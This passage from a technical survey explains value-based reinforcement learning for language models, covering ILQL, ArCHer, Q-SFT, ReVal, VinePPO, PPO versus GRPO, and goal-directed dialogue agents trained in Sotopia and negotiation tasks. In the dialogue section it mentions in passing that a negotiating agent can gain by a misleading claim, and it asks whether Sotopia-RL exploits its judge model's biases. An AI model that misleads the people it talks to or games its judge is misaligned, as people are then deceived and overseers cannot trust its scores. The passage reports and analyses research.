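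If a 200-token conversation has a single reward at the end, that reward may have to pass back through 200 estimates. Zhou and colleagues proved that treating each token as an action, rather than each reply, makes the worst-case error bound for advantages γ√L times as large, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the bound is 7.6 times as large.

Taking the maximum biases the value estimates upward. If ten possible next tokens are each worth 0.5 and the estimates have random errors of about 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.65 on average. The update passes this inflated value back to the previous token, where taking the maximum can inflate it again.

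A pretrained model also outputs probabilities instead of values, so most methods add a new output layer, called a head, that starts with random weights. Hong, Dragan and Levine argue that this discards part of what the model learned in pretraining, because the head can use the model's internal representation of the text but not the probabilities the model gives to each token. The training targets are also estimates, which change during training.

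### ILQL: reweighting an imitator

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) tackled the bias in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. Their method, ILQL, starts with ordinary SFT on all the recordings, good and bad. This gives a base policy, π_b. A second model then learns Q and V for every token, using two losses:

loss for Q = (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

loss for V = w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))², with w = τ if Q is above V and 1 − τ if it is below.

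The uneven weight replaces the maximum. Suppose the recordings contain two replies to a customer, one used 80% of the time with a Q of 0.3 and the other 20% of the time with a Q of 0.8. With τ = 0.5, V is the mean Q, 0.40. With τ = 0.9, V rises to about 0.65. V therefore moves towards the Q of the best reply in the data, and the learner never has to search through replies outside the data. A third model, a slowly updated copy of the second, keeps the targets steady.

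ILQL doesn't train a new policy. When the model writes, it adjusts the base policy's probabilities:

π(a | s) is proportional to π_b(a | s) · exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

With β = 5 and V = 0.40, the two replies change as follows:

| Reply | Base probability | Q | Q − V | exp(5(Q − V)) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a price | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Ask about sleeping position | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 7.39 | 0.75 |

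The expected reward rises from 0.40 to about 0.68. V is the same for both replies, so it cancels out when the new probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the question's true value is 0.1, so the estimate of 0.8 is too high. The rule produces the same new probabilities, but the expected reward falls from 0.26 to 0.15. With the correct Q-value, it would have risen to 0.28. Errors on rare tokens can do even more damage. If a token has a base probability of 0.1% and its Q-value is too high by 1, the rule multiplies its weight by e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises to about 13%.

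Q-value estimates are least reliable for rare tokens because the recordings contain few examples of them. Snell and colleagues therefore add a small loss that raises the Q-values of recorded tokens relative to all others. This loss has the same form as the imitation loss but uses Q-values in place of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

They tested ILQL with GPT-2 on the picture-guessing task that Levine describes. With the original reward, for which the recordings were already nearly optimal, ILQL scored −5.21 and filtered imitation −5.07, a difference within the margin of error. With a penalty for questions that drew yes-or-no answers, ILQL scored −5.57, filtered imitation −7.48 and plain SFT −10.85. A simpler method that improves the policy only once scored −5.91, achieving about four-fifths of ILQL's gain over filtered imitation.

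The results on Reddit comments were similar. Comments scored 0 if a filter found them harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic. ILQL and the one-step method both averaged 0.0, and filtered imitation averaged −0.74. ILQL trained to win upvotes scored almost perfectly on that reward but −5 for toxicity, with no variation. This suggests it wrote nearly the same comment every time.

Snell and colleagues say ILQL takes about twice as long to train as supervised methods. The difference was much larger on one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, where ILQL, a token-level method, took more than ten days and filtered imitation took less than one day.

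### ArCHer: one value per reply

ArCHer shortens the chain of estimates by learning values for whole replies. A value model that guides the training of a policy is called a critic, and ArCHer trains one in each round:

1. The policy talks to the environment, and a replay buffer stores each reply with the state before it, the reward and the state after it.
2. The critic learns Q for stored replies by minimising (Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))².
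3. The current policy writes new replies in the stored states. The critic learns V by minimising (V(s) − Q(s, a))² on these replies, so V is an average over what the policy would do now.
4. The policy writes more replies, and REINFORCE treats the critic's advantage for each one as its reward. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage.

Only the first step requires interaction with the environment. The other steps can reuse old conversations because Q estimates the value of a particular reply, regardless of which policy wrote it.

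In Twenty Questions, where a model identifies a hidden word by asking yes-or-no questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 attempts to score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. These figures measure attempts rather than computation, and PPO discards its attempts after each update. Filtered imitation learned quickly on most tasks but then stopped improving, while ArCHer kept improving.

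ArCHer's lead over filtered imitation was smaller when both learned only from recorded games of Twenty Questions. Its best version scored −14.1, and filtered imitation scored −15.4. That version imitated recorded replies, giving more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. When the policy was instead trained with REINFORCE, which let it choose replies outside the recordings, the score fell to −20, the lowest possible. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to overestimated values. Trying those replies in new games would have exposed the errors.

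### Q-SFT: values stored as probabilities

Hong, Dragan and Levine avoid the new head by storing values in the token probabilities themselves. Their method, Q-SFT, assumes that the total reward lies between 0 and 1. For each recorded action, it computes a weight

w = r + γ · max [ p(a′ | s′) / π_b(a′ | s′) ],

where π_b is again an imitator of the recordings and p is the model that stores the values. It then minimises a weighted imitation loss:

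loss = −w · log p(a | s) − (1 − w) · average of log p(a″ | s) over all other actions a″.

If w is 1, this is ordinary SFT. If w is 0.3, the recorded action gets 30% of the weight, and the other actions share the remaining 70% equally. With a large vocabulary, each share is tiny, so p(a | s) ends up close to π_b(a | s) times Q(s, a). In the two-reply example, p would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the price and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the question. Dividing p by the base probabilities recovers the Q-values, which is why the formula for w contains this division.

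Hong, Dragan and Levine proved that p is never higher than the true Q-value of the best policy, for all actions with more than a negligible value. This protects against overestimation, but it doesn't preserve the ranking of actions. Quoting a price has a p of 0.24 and asking the question has a p of 0.16, even though the question is the better reply. Their rule for acting multiplies the base probability by exp(βp), without first dividing p by π_b. With β = 5, it would raise the probability of quoting a price from 0.80 to about 0.86 and lower the expected reward from 0.40 to 0.37.

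In practice, Q-SFT did well. The table gives average scores, with the success rate in per cent for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks:

| Task | SFT | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld, average of six task types | 13.7 | 9.5 | 22.0 |

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Q-SFT scored 0.63, offline ArCHer 0.57 and SFT 0.55.

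The pattern partly supports the argument about pretraining. The Wordle models started from random weights, so there was no pretraining to lose, and Q-SFT and ILQL tied. On the two tasks in the table with pretrained models, Q-SFT did better. Its lead on Twenty Questions also grew with model size when the models had only a tenth of the data. The chess result doesn't fit as well, because those models also started from random weights and Q-SFT still beat ILQL.

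However, the imitation baseline was weak because it copied all the recorded attempts, and only 34% of those in ALFWorld had succeeded. The comparison did not include a baseline that imitated only the successful attempts, which would have shown how much of the gain came from ignoring failures.

### ReVal: reusing old rollouts in mathematics

*Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses no separate head. Its method, ReVal, treats a model's logits as Q-values. If V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all tokens, then log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding 1 to every logit raises V by 1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits can store a value without changing the model's output.

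The loss follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β, in which π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms, that formula is

log Z + log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] − r/β = 0.

ReVal replaces log Z with the change in V at the prompt and minimises the square of the left side:

loss = ( V(x) − V₀(x) + log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] − r/β )².

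Suppose the starting model solves the counting problem 25% of the time and β is 0.5. The loss is zero when V(x) has risen by 0.95, each right answer is 2.8 times as likely as before, and each wrong one is 0.39 times as likely, which brings the success rate to 71%. The zero-loss condition has to hold for every response, including those from older versions of the model, so ReVal can train on old rollouts. *VIMPO* (2026) also derives values from the policy, but estimates the value at the prompt from a group of rollouts, as GRPO does.

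ReVal kept its 5,120 most recent rollouts, added 1,024 in each round and made two updates per round, so it used each rollout about twice. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, it scored 32.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.4% for GRPO, and 33.3% on GPQA's science questions, compared with 28.8%. Its average over seven benchmarks was 2.2 points higher than GRPO's. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average was 1.2 points higher, but GRPO scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 (34.8% versus 34.0%).

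The differences are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 2.7 points is less than one problem. GPQA questions have four options, and both starting models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare ReVal with RFT, so the results don't show how well ReVal does against imitation.

Reusing rollouts saves time because generating text is slow. Wang and colleagues measured 36.8 seconds for generation and 2.8 seconds for an update. With one rollout per prompt, ReVal took 18% less time than GRPO to reach its best results. This setting is unfavourable to GRPO, which needs several rollouts per prompt to compute its baseline.

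ReVal also has trouble learning from failures. When the reward is 0, the loss mainly pulls the model back towards its starting point and doesn't push it away from the wrong answer. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, gave better results on the 7-billion-parameter model. Without periodic updates to the reference model π₀, progress stopped after about 200 steps.

### A critic that writes its judgement

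A single number can show that a reply is bad, but not what is wrong with it. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a critic that assesses replies in words. One language model fills every role, with a different prompt for each.

The critic first learns to write a short summary of what will happen after a given action. Its training target comes from a Bellman update in text. The model reads the next state in the recording, predicts what will follow it and merges the two into one description. The critic then learns to give that description from the earlier state:

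critic loss = KL divergence from the merged descriptions to the critic's own predictions.

Like the ordinary Bellman update, this requires only one recorded step at a time, so old data remain usable. The model then reads the prediction, writes a critique of the action and proposes a better one, a⁺. The policy learns to produce the better action directly:

policy loss = −log π(a⁺ | s).

This is the imitation loss, with the model's own corrected actions as the demonstrations.

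In one customer-service example, a customer asks for "a couple of exchanges", but the shop's rules allow only one change to an order. The agent is about to submit the first exchange. According to the critique, the second would then fail, so the agent instead asks whether the customer wants to change anything else. A low Q-value could discourage the premature exchange, but it wouldn't provide this question.

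The table gives success rates in per cent. The service tasks come from τ-bench, and the models trained only on the retail ones.

| Model and training | Hard MATH problems | Twenty Questions | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RFT | 49.8 | 12.6 | 21 | 13 |
| 7B, PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| 7B, GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| 7B, written critic | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
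| 32B, RFT | 69.4 | 22.0 | 35 | 29 |
| 32B, PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| 32B, GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| 32B, written critic | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

RFT used fresh rollouts in every round but came last in almost every comparison. The written critic helped most on tasks with several turns. On MATH, a whole solution counts as one action, so there is no later step to predict. A version without learned values did slightly better there with the smaller model, at 57.1%. With the larger model, the lead over PPO on retail service was only 4 points, which could be due to chance in a test of 500 scenarios.

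All methods had the same number of gradient steps, but the written critic also has to generate predictions, critiques and revisions, so the computation wasn't equal. The method also depends on the base model's ability to foresee problems and correct them. A related method that Hong, Liu and colleagues tested produced almost entirely positive assessments on τ-bench, which gave the policy little to learn from.

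### Critics that miss the decisive step

PPO uses a critic's value estimates in a more limited way, as a baseline for scoring fresh rollouts. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate these estimates are. They took intermediate steps from solutions to MATH problems, sampled 256 continuations from each and used the success rate as the true value. For most of training, PPO's critic did little better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps.

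The critic explained 70–90% of the variation in rewards, so the standard measure of a critic's quality did not reveal its weakness. A critic can score this well by recognising which problems are easy and which attempts are going well overall, without locating the step that changed the outcome.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation. With one outcome reward R, the critic's target is R at every token. If v is the prediction at a token and v̄ is the average prediction over the attempt, then

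average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v − v̄)².

The last term penalises any change in value within an attempt. In the failed counting solution, the true chance of success was 25% at the start, 50% after the correct count and 5% after the wrong subtraction. A critic that predicted these values would have a loss of 0.105 on the attempt, while one that predicted their average, 26.7%, throughout would have a loss of only 0.071. If many attempts passed through the same three states, predicting the true values would give the lowest average loss, but in text most states appear only once. Neighbouring states are also almost identical, so training on every token repeats nearly the same update.

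Li, Yan and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with a fourth near the end of long ones. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.6% over seven maths benchmarks with this method, compared with 37.6% with standard PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the respective figures were 50.5%, 48.5% and 47.9%. Three randomly placed points gave only 36.6% on the smaller model. Random placement also limits the penalty to three predictions, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation, and spacing evidently matters too.

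### Sampling instead of predicting

In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampling. VinePPO scores each step much as the first-pit method does, by restarting the model and measuring the change in its success rate, but it uses nine continuations and updates the policy with these scores throughout training. The estimates are unbiased but noisy. When the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a decisive mistake but not a minor one.

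VinePPO generates about 50 extra continuations for a six-step solution, so each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But it needed far fewer rounds, and on MATH it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and one-third with the smaller one. It also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that the larger model's critic required.

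VinePPO also beat GRPO and an iterated form of RFT on MATH and GSM8K. All methods trained on 64 attempts per problem, but VinePPO's extra continuations didn't count towards this limit. A fuller comparison would have given RFT the same total sampling budget as VinePPO.

This approach requires a way to return to an earlier state. A program can repeatedly feed a partial maths solution back into the model, but a shop can't restart a conversation with a real customer from the same point. For live conversations, the alternatives are to simulate the customer, train a critic or go without value estimates beyond the start.

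### When a value estimate pays

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO across more than 1,200 training runs. They argue that the choice between the two depends largely on batch size, the number of rollouts per update. GRPO's updates are noisy, but larger batches average out the noise. PPO's critic reduces the noise, but errors in its estimates can point the update in the wrong direction, and larger batches don't correct that.

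They measure the result by the cosine between the estimated and the true policy gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way:

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B).

B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine the method would reach with an unlimited batch. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 400, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 100 rollouts, PPO's cosine is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.16. With 10,000 rollouts, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.85. The two cosines are equal at 6,000 rollouts.

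The training results followed this pattern. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On multi-turn terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

On longer tasks, a critic keeps its advantage up to larger batch sizes. In a simulated pendulum task with 5-step attempts, GRPO overtook a PPO version that relied heavily on its critic once the batch size reached 4. The batch size needed rose to 256 for 25-step attempts and 65,536 for 200-step attempts.

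How much the critic helps also depends on how much computation rollouts take. In the terminal tasks, PPO with small batches matched GRPO with batches four times as large, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computation. The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the tests that would grade the task. *Le Critique* (2026) likewise gives its critic a reference solution. Such information doesn't bias the policy gradient if it is independent of the action being scored, given the current state.

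In these experiments, the critic seems to help mostly as a baseline. In the control tasks, scores with no bootstrapping and with light bootstrapping differed by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO also overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO in six of seven settings. A value estimate can therefore help reduce noise even when it isn't accurate enough to train other estimates.

Reusing old data is a separate reason to learn values, which Wei and colleagues didn't test. ArCHer's large saving came on tasks where each attempt required several exchanges with an environment and the critic could learn from all earlier attempts. ReVal's saving in mathematics was much smaller. A developer who has only recordings can't use GRPO or VinePPO, because both need new samples. The practical choice is then between filtered imitation and an offline method such as ILQL or Q-SFT. On the picture-guessing task,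 filtered imitation did as well as offline learning when the recordings already suited the reward, but fell behind when the reward changed.

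## Dialogue: steering a conversation to a goal

Unlike a maths problem, a customer doesn't tell the agent everything it needs to know. The customer in the mattress shop may have a budget they would rather not mention, or a partner who has to agree. The agent can find this out only by asking, and a question is rewarded only several replies later, if the agent uses the answer well.

Results are also harder to check than in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer that a program can detect. In conversation, a bad reply can help the speaker. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a negotiator who gets a better deal by making a misleading claim. Other replies only build rapport or keep the conversation going, so their contribution is hard to measure. Researchers therefore often use a language model as the judge. Training also takes thousands of conversations,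 so another language model usually plays the customer.

Imitation requires neither a judge nor a simulated customer, but the agent learns to copy mediocre conversations along with good ones. Training only on successful conversations helps, but these can still include clumsy replies, since an eager customer may buy anyway.

### Imagined conversations

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, trained dialogue agents without any recorded conversations. They had noticed that GPT-3.5, a leading model at the time, made a poor travel agent. It guessed what the traveller wanted, or sent a long list of questions if told to gather information. But it could write plausible conversations between two people, including ones that went badly, so they used it to produce training data in three steps:

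1. GPT-3.5 reads a description of the task and invents personas for the human, who might be indecisive or have little money.
2. It writes a conversation for a given persona and a given outcome, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. It revises the conversation according to a list of criteria. The human should reveal their wishes gradually, and their mood at the end should match the outcome.

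Without the third step, the imagined humans often stated their wishes unprompted, so the agent would have had no reason to learn to ask. Hong, Levine and Dragan then used ILQL to train GPT-2, a much smaller model, on the revised conversations. The idea was to use GPT-3.5 to generate examples of what people might do, and value estimates to identify which of those things worked.

The evaluation covered two tasks. In one, the agent taught a concept from reinforcement learning to someone whose background it didn't know. In the other, it recommended holiday activities from a list of 18. Twelve people talked to the trained agent and to GPT-3.5, three times each per task, and rated both from 1 to 5. For overall satisfaction, the trained agent averaged 4.2 in teaching and 4.1 in travel, compared with 2.4 and 3.5 for GPT-3.5. The trained agent asked one easy question at a time, and each question built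 on the last answer.

In another test, the travel agents talked with 50 simulated travellers played by GPT-3.5. The trained agent's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. By the end of the conversation, the success rates were 86% and 82%, a difference of only two travellers.

GPT-3.5 had no training on the task, so these results don't show whether reinforcement learning beats imitation. For that comparison, Hong and colleagues trained two more GPT-2 agents on the same imagined conversations. One imitated all of them and the other only the successful ones. The researchers expected all three agents to do about equally well in ordinary conversations, so they staged difficult ones. They posed as learners who overestimated their knowledge and as travellers who disliked the first suggestion, and then asked people to rate the transcripts:

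| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Imitation | Filtered imitation | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching: accomplished the task | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Teaching: asked useful questions | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Teaching: overall satisfaction | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Travel: accomplished the task | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Travel: asked useful questions | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Travel: overall satisfaction | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

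In one travel conversation, the customer worried about the cost. The agent trained by filtered imitation promised to respect the budget but suggested nothing cheaper, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning offered cheaper activities. Hong and colleagues had predicted this advantage because value estimates can combine parts of different conversations.

The lead is large, but it was measured on only three staged openings per task, which the researchers chose because they expected imitation to struggle there. More raters would make the averages for these conversations more precise, but wouldn't show how well the agents handle other conversations. In the travel task, reinforcement learning also hardly improved the agent's questions, although teaching the agent to ask questions was a main purpose of the method.

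### LMRL-Gym

In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on eight tasks: five text games, such as mazes and chess, and three dialogues. One dialogue is the game of 20 Questions. In Guess My City, the agent works out where the other speaker is from, and it can ask open questions, for example about local food, as well as yes-or-no ones. In Car Dealer, it tries to sell a car at a high price to one of three types of buyer, such as one who likes discounts.

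GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 conversations for the two guessing games. Abdulhai and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model on each side of these conversations and had the two models produce 100,000 more. They made 19,000 Car Dealer conversations in a similar way. The simulated speakers that helped produce the data also served as the other party in the tests.

One of the methods, Monte Carlo values, is simpler than ILQL. It trains a model to predict the reward that each recorded conversation went on to earn, and then uses the predictions to adjust an imitator's probabilities. This allows only one step of improvement, whereas ILQL can in principle make several. In the table, 0 is the lowest possible reward, 50 is the average in the data and 100 is the highest possible:

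| Method | 20 Questions | Guess My City | Car Dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.1 | 30.0 | 44.5 |
| Filtered imitation | 77.1 | 48.0 | 54.8 |
| Filtered imitation of new conversations | 55.2 | 31.6 | 40.4 |
| Monte Carlo values | 87.1 | 88.0 | 57.2 |
| ILQL | 82.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 |
| PPO | 72.9 | 49.9 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4 with examples, no training | 95.7 | 92.3 | 53.5 |

Among the trained agents, the one using Monte Carlo values did best on all three dialogue tasks. ILQL did better on mazes and Wordle, where the language is simpler. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that ILQL's chain of estimates is harder to learn from complex text. Monte Carlo training fits each prediction directly to the final reward, so errors can't pass from one estimate to the next.

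Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning beat imitation on all tasks, but in the dialogues this is true only of the best reinforcement learning method. Filtered imitation beat ILQL and PPO on Car Dealer, where it was only 2.4 points behind Monte Carlo values, and it beat PPO on 20 Questions. The clear win for value estimates was on Guess My City, by 40 points. PPO might have done better with more samples, since Abdulhai and colleagues limited it to fewer than 100,000 and found its training unstable.

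GPT-4 scored highest on both guessing games without training on them. Abdulhai and colleagues think this is because the simulated players were trained on text generated by GPT-3.5, a related model. They present the tasks as a test of learning algorithms and don't claim that a high score shows skill with real people.

### A reward for each reply

Sotopia is a simulated social environment in which two agents act out a scene, such as a negotiation, and each has a goal that the other can't see. After the conversation, GPT-4o scores how well an agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. Sotopia-π, an early training method for this environment, trained a model to imitate a stronger model's conversations and then its own better conversations, so it was a form of filtered imitation.

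Yu and colleagues' method, Sotopia-RL, gives each reply its own reward. After a conversation ends, GPT-4o rates each reply's contribution to the goal from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is this rating times the conversation's final score. If a mattress conversation scored 8, a crucial question rated 0.9 would earn 7.2, and a greeting rated 0.2 would earn 1.6. GPT-4o rates contributions to the relationship and to learning useful information in the same way. The method rescales the three rewards and averages them.

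A reward model then learns to predict this average from the conversation up to and including the reply. GRPO uses the predictions to train the policy, one reply at a time. These predictions are much like Q-values, because the reward model must predict how a reply will turn out. However, its targets are GPT-4o's judgments of each reply, not measured changes in the chance of success.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B played 14 difficult scenes with a partner that had learned by imitation. The table gives the goal scores from GPT-4o and from people:

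| Training | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 6.76 | not reported |
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, same reward for every reply | 5.61 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, goal reward for each reply | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Sotopia-RL, three rewards for each reply | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation only when each reply had its own reward. When every reply received the final score as its reward, the model scored more than a point below imitation. These rewards also had to be assigned in hindsight. When GPT-4o rated replies without seeing the rest of the conversation, the trained model scored 6.69, slightly below imitation.

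Human raters confirmed only part of the improvement. Training with the goal reward alone raised the score over Sotopia-π by 0.37 in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.39 in human ratings. Adding the other two rewards raised it by another 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.09 in human ratings, so most of that second gain may reflect how GPT-4o rates conversations.

Yu and colleagues argue that their method doesn't exploit its judge, because it also did better with five different judge models, five partners and human raters. These checks are evidence that the improvement is real, but human raters scored the method only 0.48 above Sotopia-π, about half the 0.97 lead in GPT-4o's ratings. The five judges are all language models, so they could share some of GPT-4o's biases.

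The 7-billion-parameter model also outscored GPT-4o, which had supplied the demonstrations and the ratings. With GPT-4o as the partner, the model scored 7.17 and GPT-4o scored 6.97.

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced GPT-4o's assessment of each reply with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. Each member's share is the average of what that member adds when the members join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Here the members are the replies. To value a set of replies, the method rebuilds the conversation with only those replies and the partner's answers to them, has two models continue it twice, and averages the scores.

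In one of their examples with three replies, the second reply adds 1.2 in the two orders where it joins first. It adds 0.8 after the first reply, 1.0 after the third, and 0.6 in the two orders where it joins last. Its Shapley value is

(1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.9.

A conversation with ten replies has 1,024 possible sets, so the method samples at most 200 of them and estimates the rest.

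With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, SAVOIR scored 7.18 on the difficult scenes. Feng and colleagues reran Sotopia-RL and got 6.68, but Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for the same setting, so SAVOIR's lead is either 0.50 or 0.01 points, depending on which figure is right. Five human experts rated SAVOIR's replies higher for strategy, giving them an average of 4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for Sotopia-RL. The main comparison doesn't include plain imitation.

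The gains were smaller with an unfamiliar partner. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, SAVOIR scored 6.64 and Sotopia-RL scored 6.54. SAVOIR's score was a further 17.8% lower with Gemini 3 Pro. Some decline is natural, because a more skilful partner pursues its own goal more effectively.

### Training on one reply at a time

A shop usually collects conversations for days or weeks before it retrains its agent. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, designed a method for this schedule, which they first called Iterative PPO and now call IterPO. Each round has three steps:

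1. The current policy π talks to customers, and the system records the conversations and their outcomes.
2. A model learns to predict the reward that followed each reply. Its prediction is an estimate of Q for the policy π.
3. GRPO trains the policy on single replies in the recorded conversations, with the estimate of Q as the reward. The result is a new policy π′.

The third step involves no customer, real or simulated, because the estimate of Q stands in for the rest of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues proved that improving single replies in this way improves whole conversations. If, in every state s,

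average of Q(s, a) over replies from π′ ≥ average of Q(s, a) over replies from π,

then the new policy's expected reward is at least as high as the old one's from any starting point. To see why, suppose the agent uses π′ for its first reply and π for the rest. By assumption, this is at least as good as using π throughout. The same reasoning then applies to the second reply, the third and so on, until π′ has replaced π everywhere.

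In the earlier mattress example, asking about budget had a Q of 0.45 and quoting a price had a Q of 0.15, and the model did each half the time. A new policy that always asks would raise the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.45, even if its later replies stayed the same. The next round estimates Q again under the improved policy, so each round can improve on the last. The proof assumes that Q is exact, but the estimates may be poor for replies that the old policy rarely tried.

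Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six negotiations, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and a fixed copy of the same model as the other party. A program computed the reward from the terms of the deal, so there was no judge to please. Filtered imitation copied the agent's messages from conversations that ended in agreement. Every method had four rounds of 400 conversations, and the table gives average rewards on new cases:

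| Negotiation | Starting model | Filtered imitation | GRPO, immediate reward only | ArCHer | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling goods on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
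| Agreeing a joint project | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

IterPO had the highest reward on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a negotiation over camping supplies, the highest score was 0.54, achieved by a method trained only on whether each conversation ended in agreement. Estimating future reward made little difference when selling goods, where IterPO scored 0.55 and the version without the estimate scored 0.54. It helped more in three of the four negotiations over several items, but not in the one over camping supplies.

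The comparison puts imitation at a disadvantage because the filter kept every agreement, however bad the deal was for the agent. Copying only the best deals would have been a stronger baseline. The reward also shrinks by 10% with every turn, but a filter for agreement doesn't favour fast deals. A deal worth 1.0 on the fifth turn counts as 0.66, less than a deal worth 0.8 on the second turn, which counts as 0.72. IterPO did reach agreement sooner, but the deals themselves also improved on all six tasks.

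Since the same simulated negotiator appeared in training and testing, some of the improvement may be specific to that opponent. But the trained agents also learned tactics that should work elsewhere. In the job and item-sharing tasks, they revealed less about their own priorities and made better use of what the other side revealed. They also conceded low-priority issues in return for gains on more important ones.

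### Simulating a change of mind

Some simulated users agree too easily, while others refuse whatever the agent says. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, built a simulated user that keeps a record of its beliefs, desires, intentions and mood. When the agent tries to influence this user, a language model proposes a change to the record, and fixed rules limit the size of that change.

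Ma and colleagues tested the simulator by giving it increasingly strong arguments or offers. Its responses became steadily more favourable on all three tasks: emotional support, asking for donations and haggling over a price. A language model judged the simulator's replies more natural than those of ordinary simulated users, but in haggling it didn't find them clearly more consistent.

Their agent chooses a strategy, such as asking for information, and then writes a reply that carries it out. Training separates the value of the two choices. If V is the expected reward before either choice, U the expected reward once the strategy is fixed, and Q the expected reward once the wording is fixed too, then

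Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U).

Suppose V is 0.30, choosing to ask a question raises it to 0.40, and wording the question bluntly then lowers it to 0.35. The strategy gets credit of +0.10 and the wording gets −0.05, so training can favour questions while discouraging bluntness. The method estimates these values by returning to a saved point in the conversation and trying two strategies with two wordings each. This is possible because the simulated user's state of mind can be restored.

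The starting point was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had imitated human conversations and others written by GPT-5.5. The table gives rewards between 0 and 1 on 100 test cases per task:

| Training | Emotional support | Donations | Haggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Then reinforcement learning without separate values | 0.549 | 0.380 | 0.389 |
| Then reinforcement learning with separate values | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |

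The full method improved on imitation by 0.04 to 0.05, or four more donors out of 100 in the donation task. Without the separate values, reinforcement learning made the imitation-trained model worse on every task, much as it did in Sotopia when every reply had the same reward.

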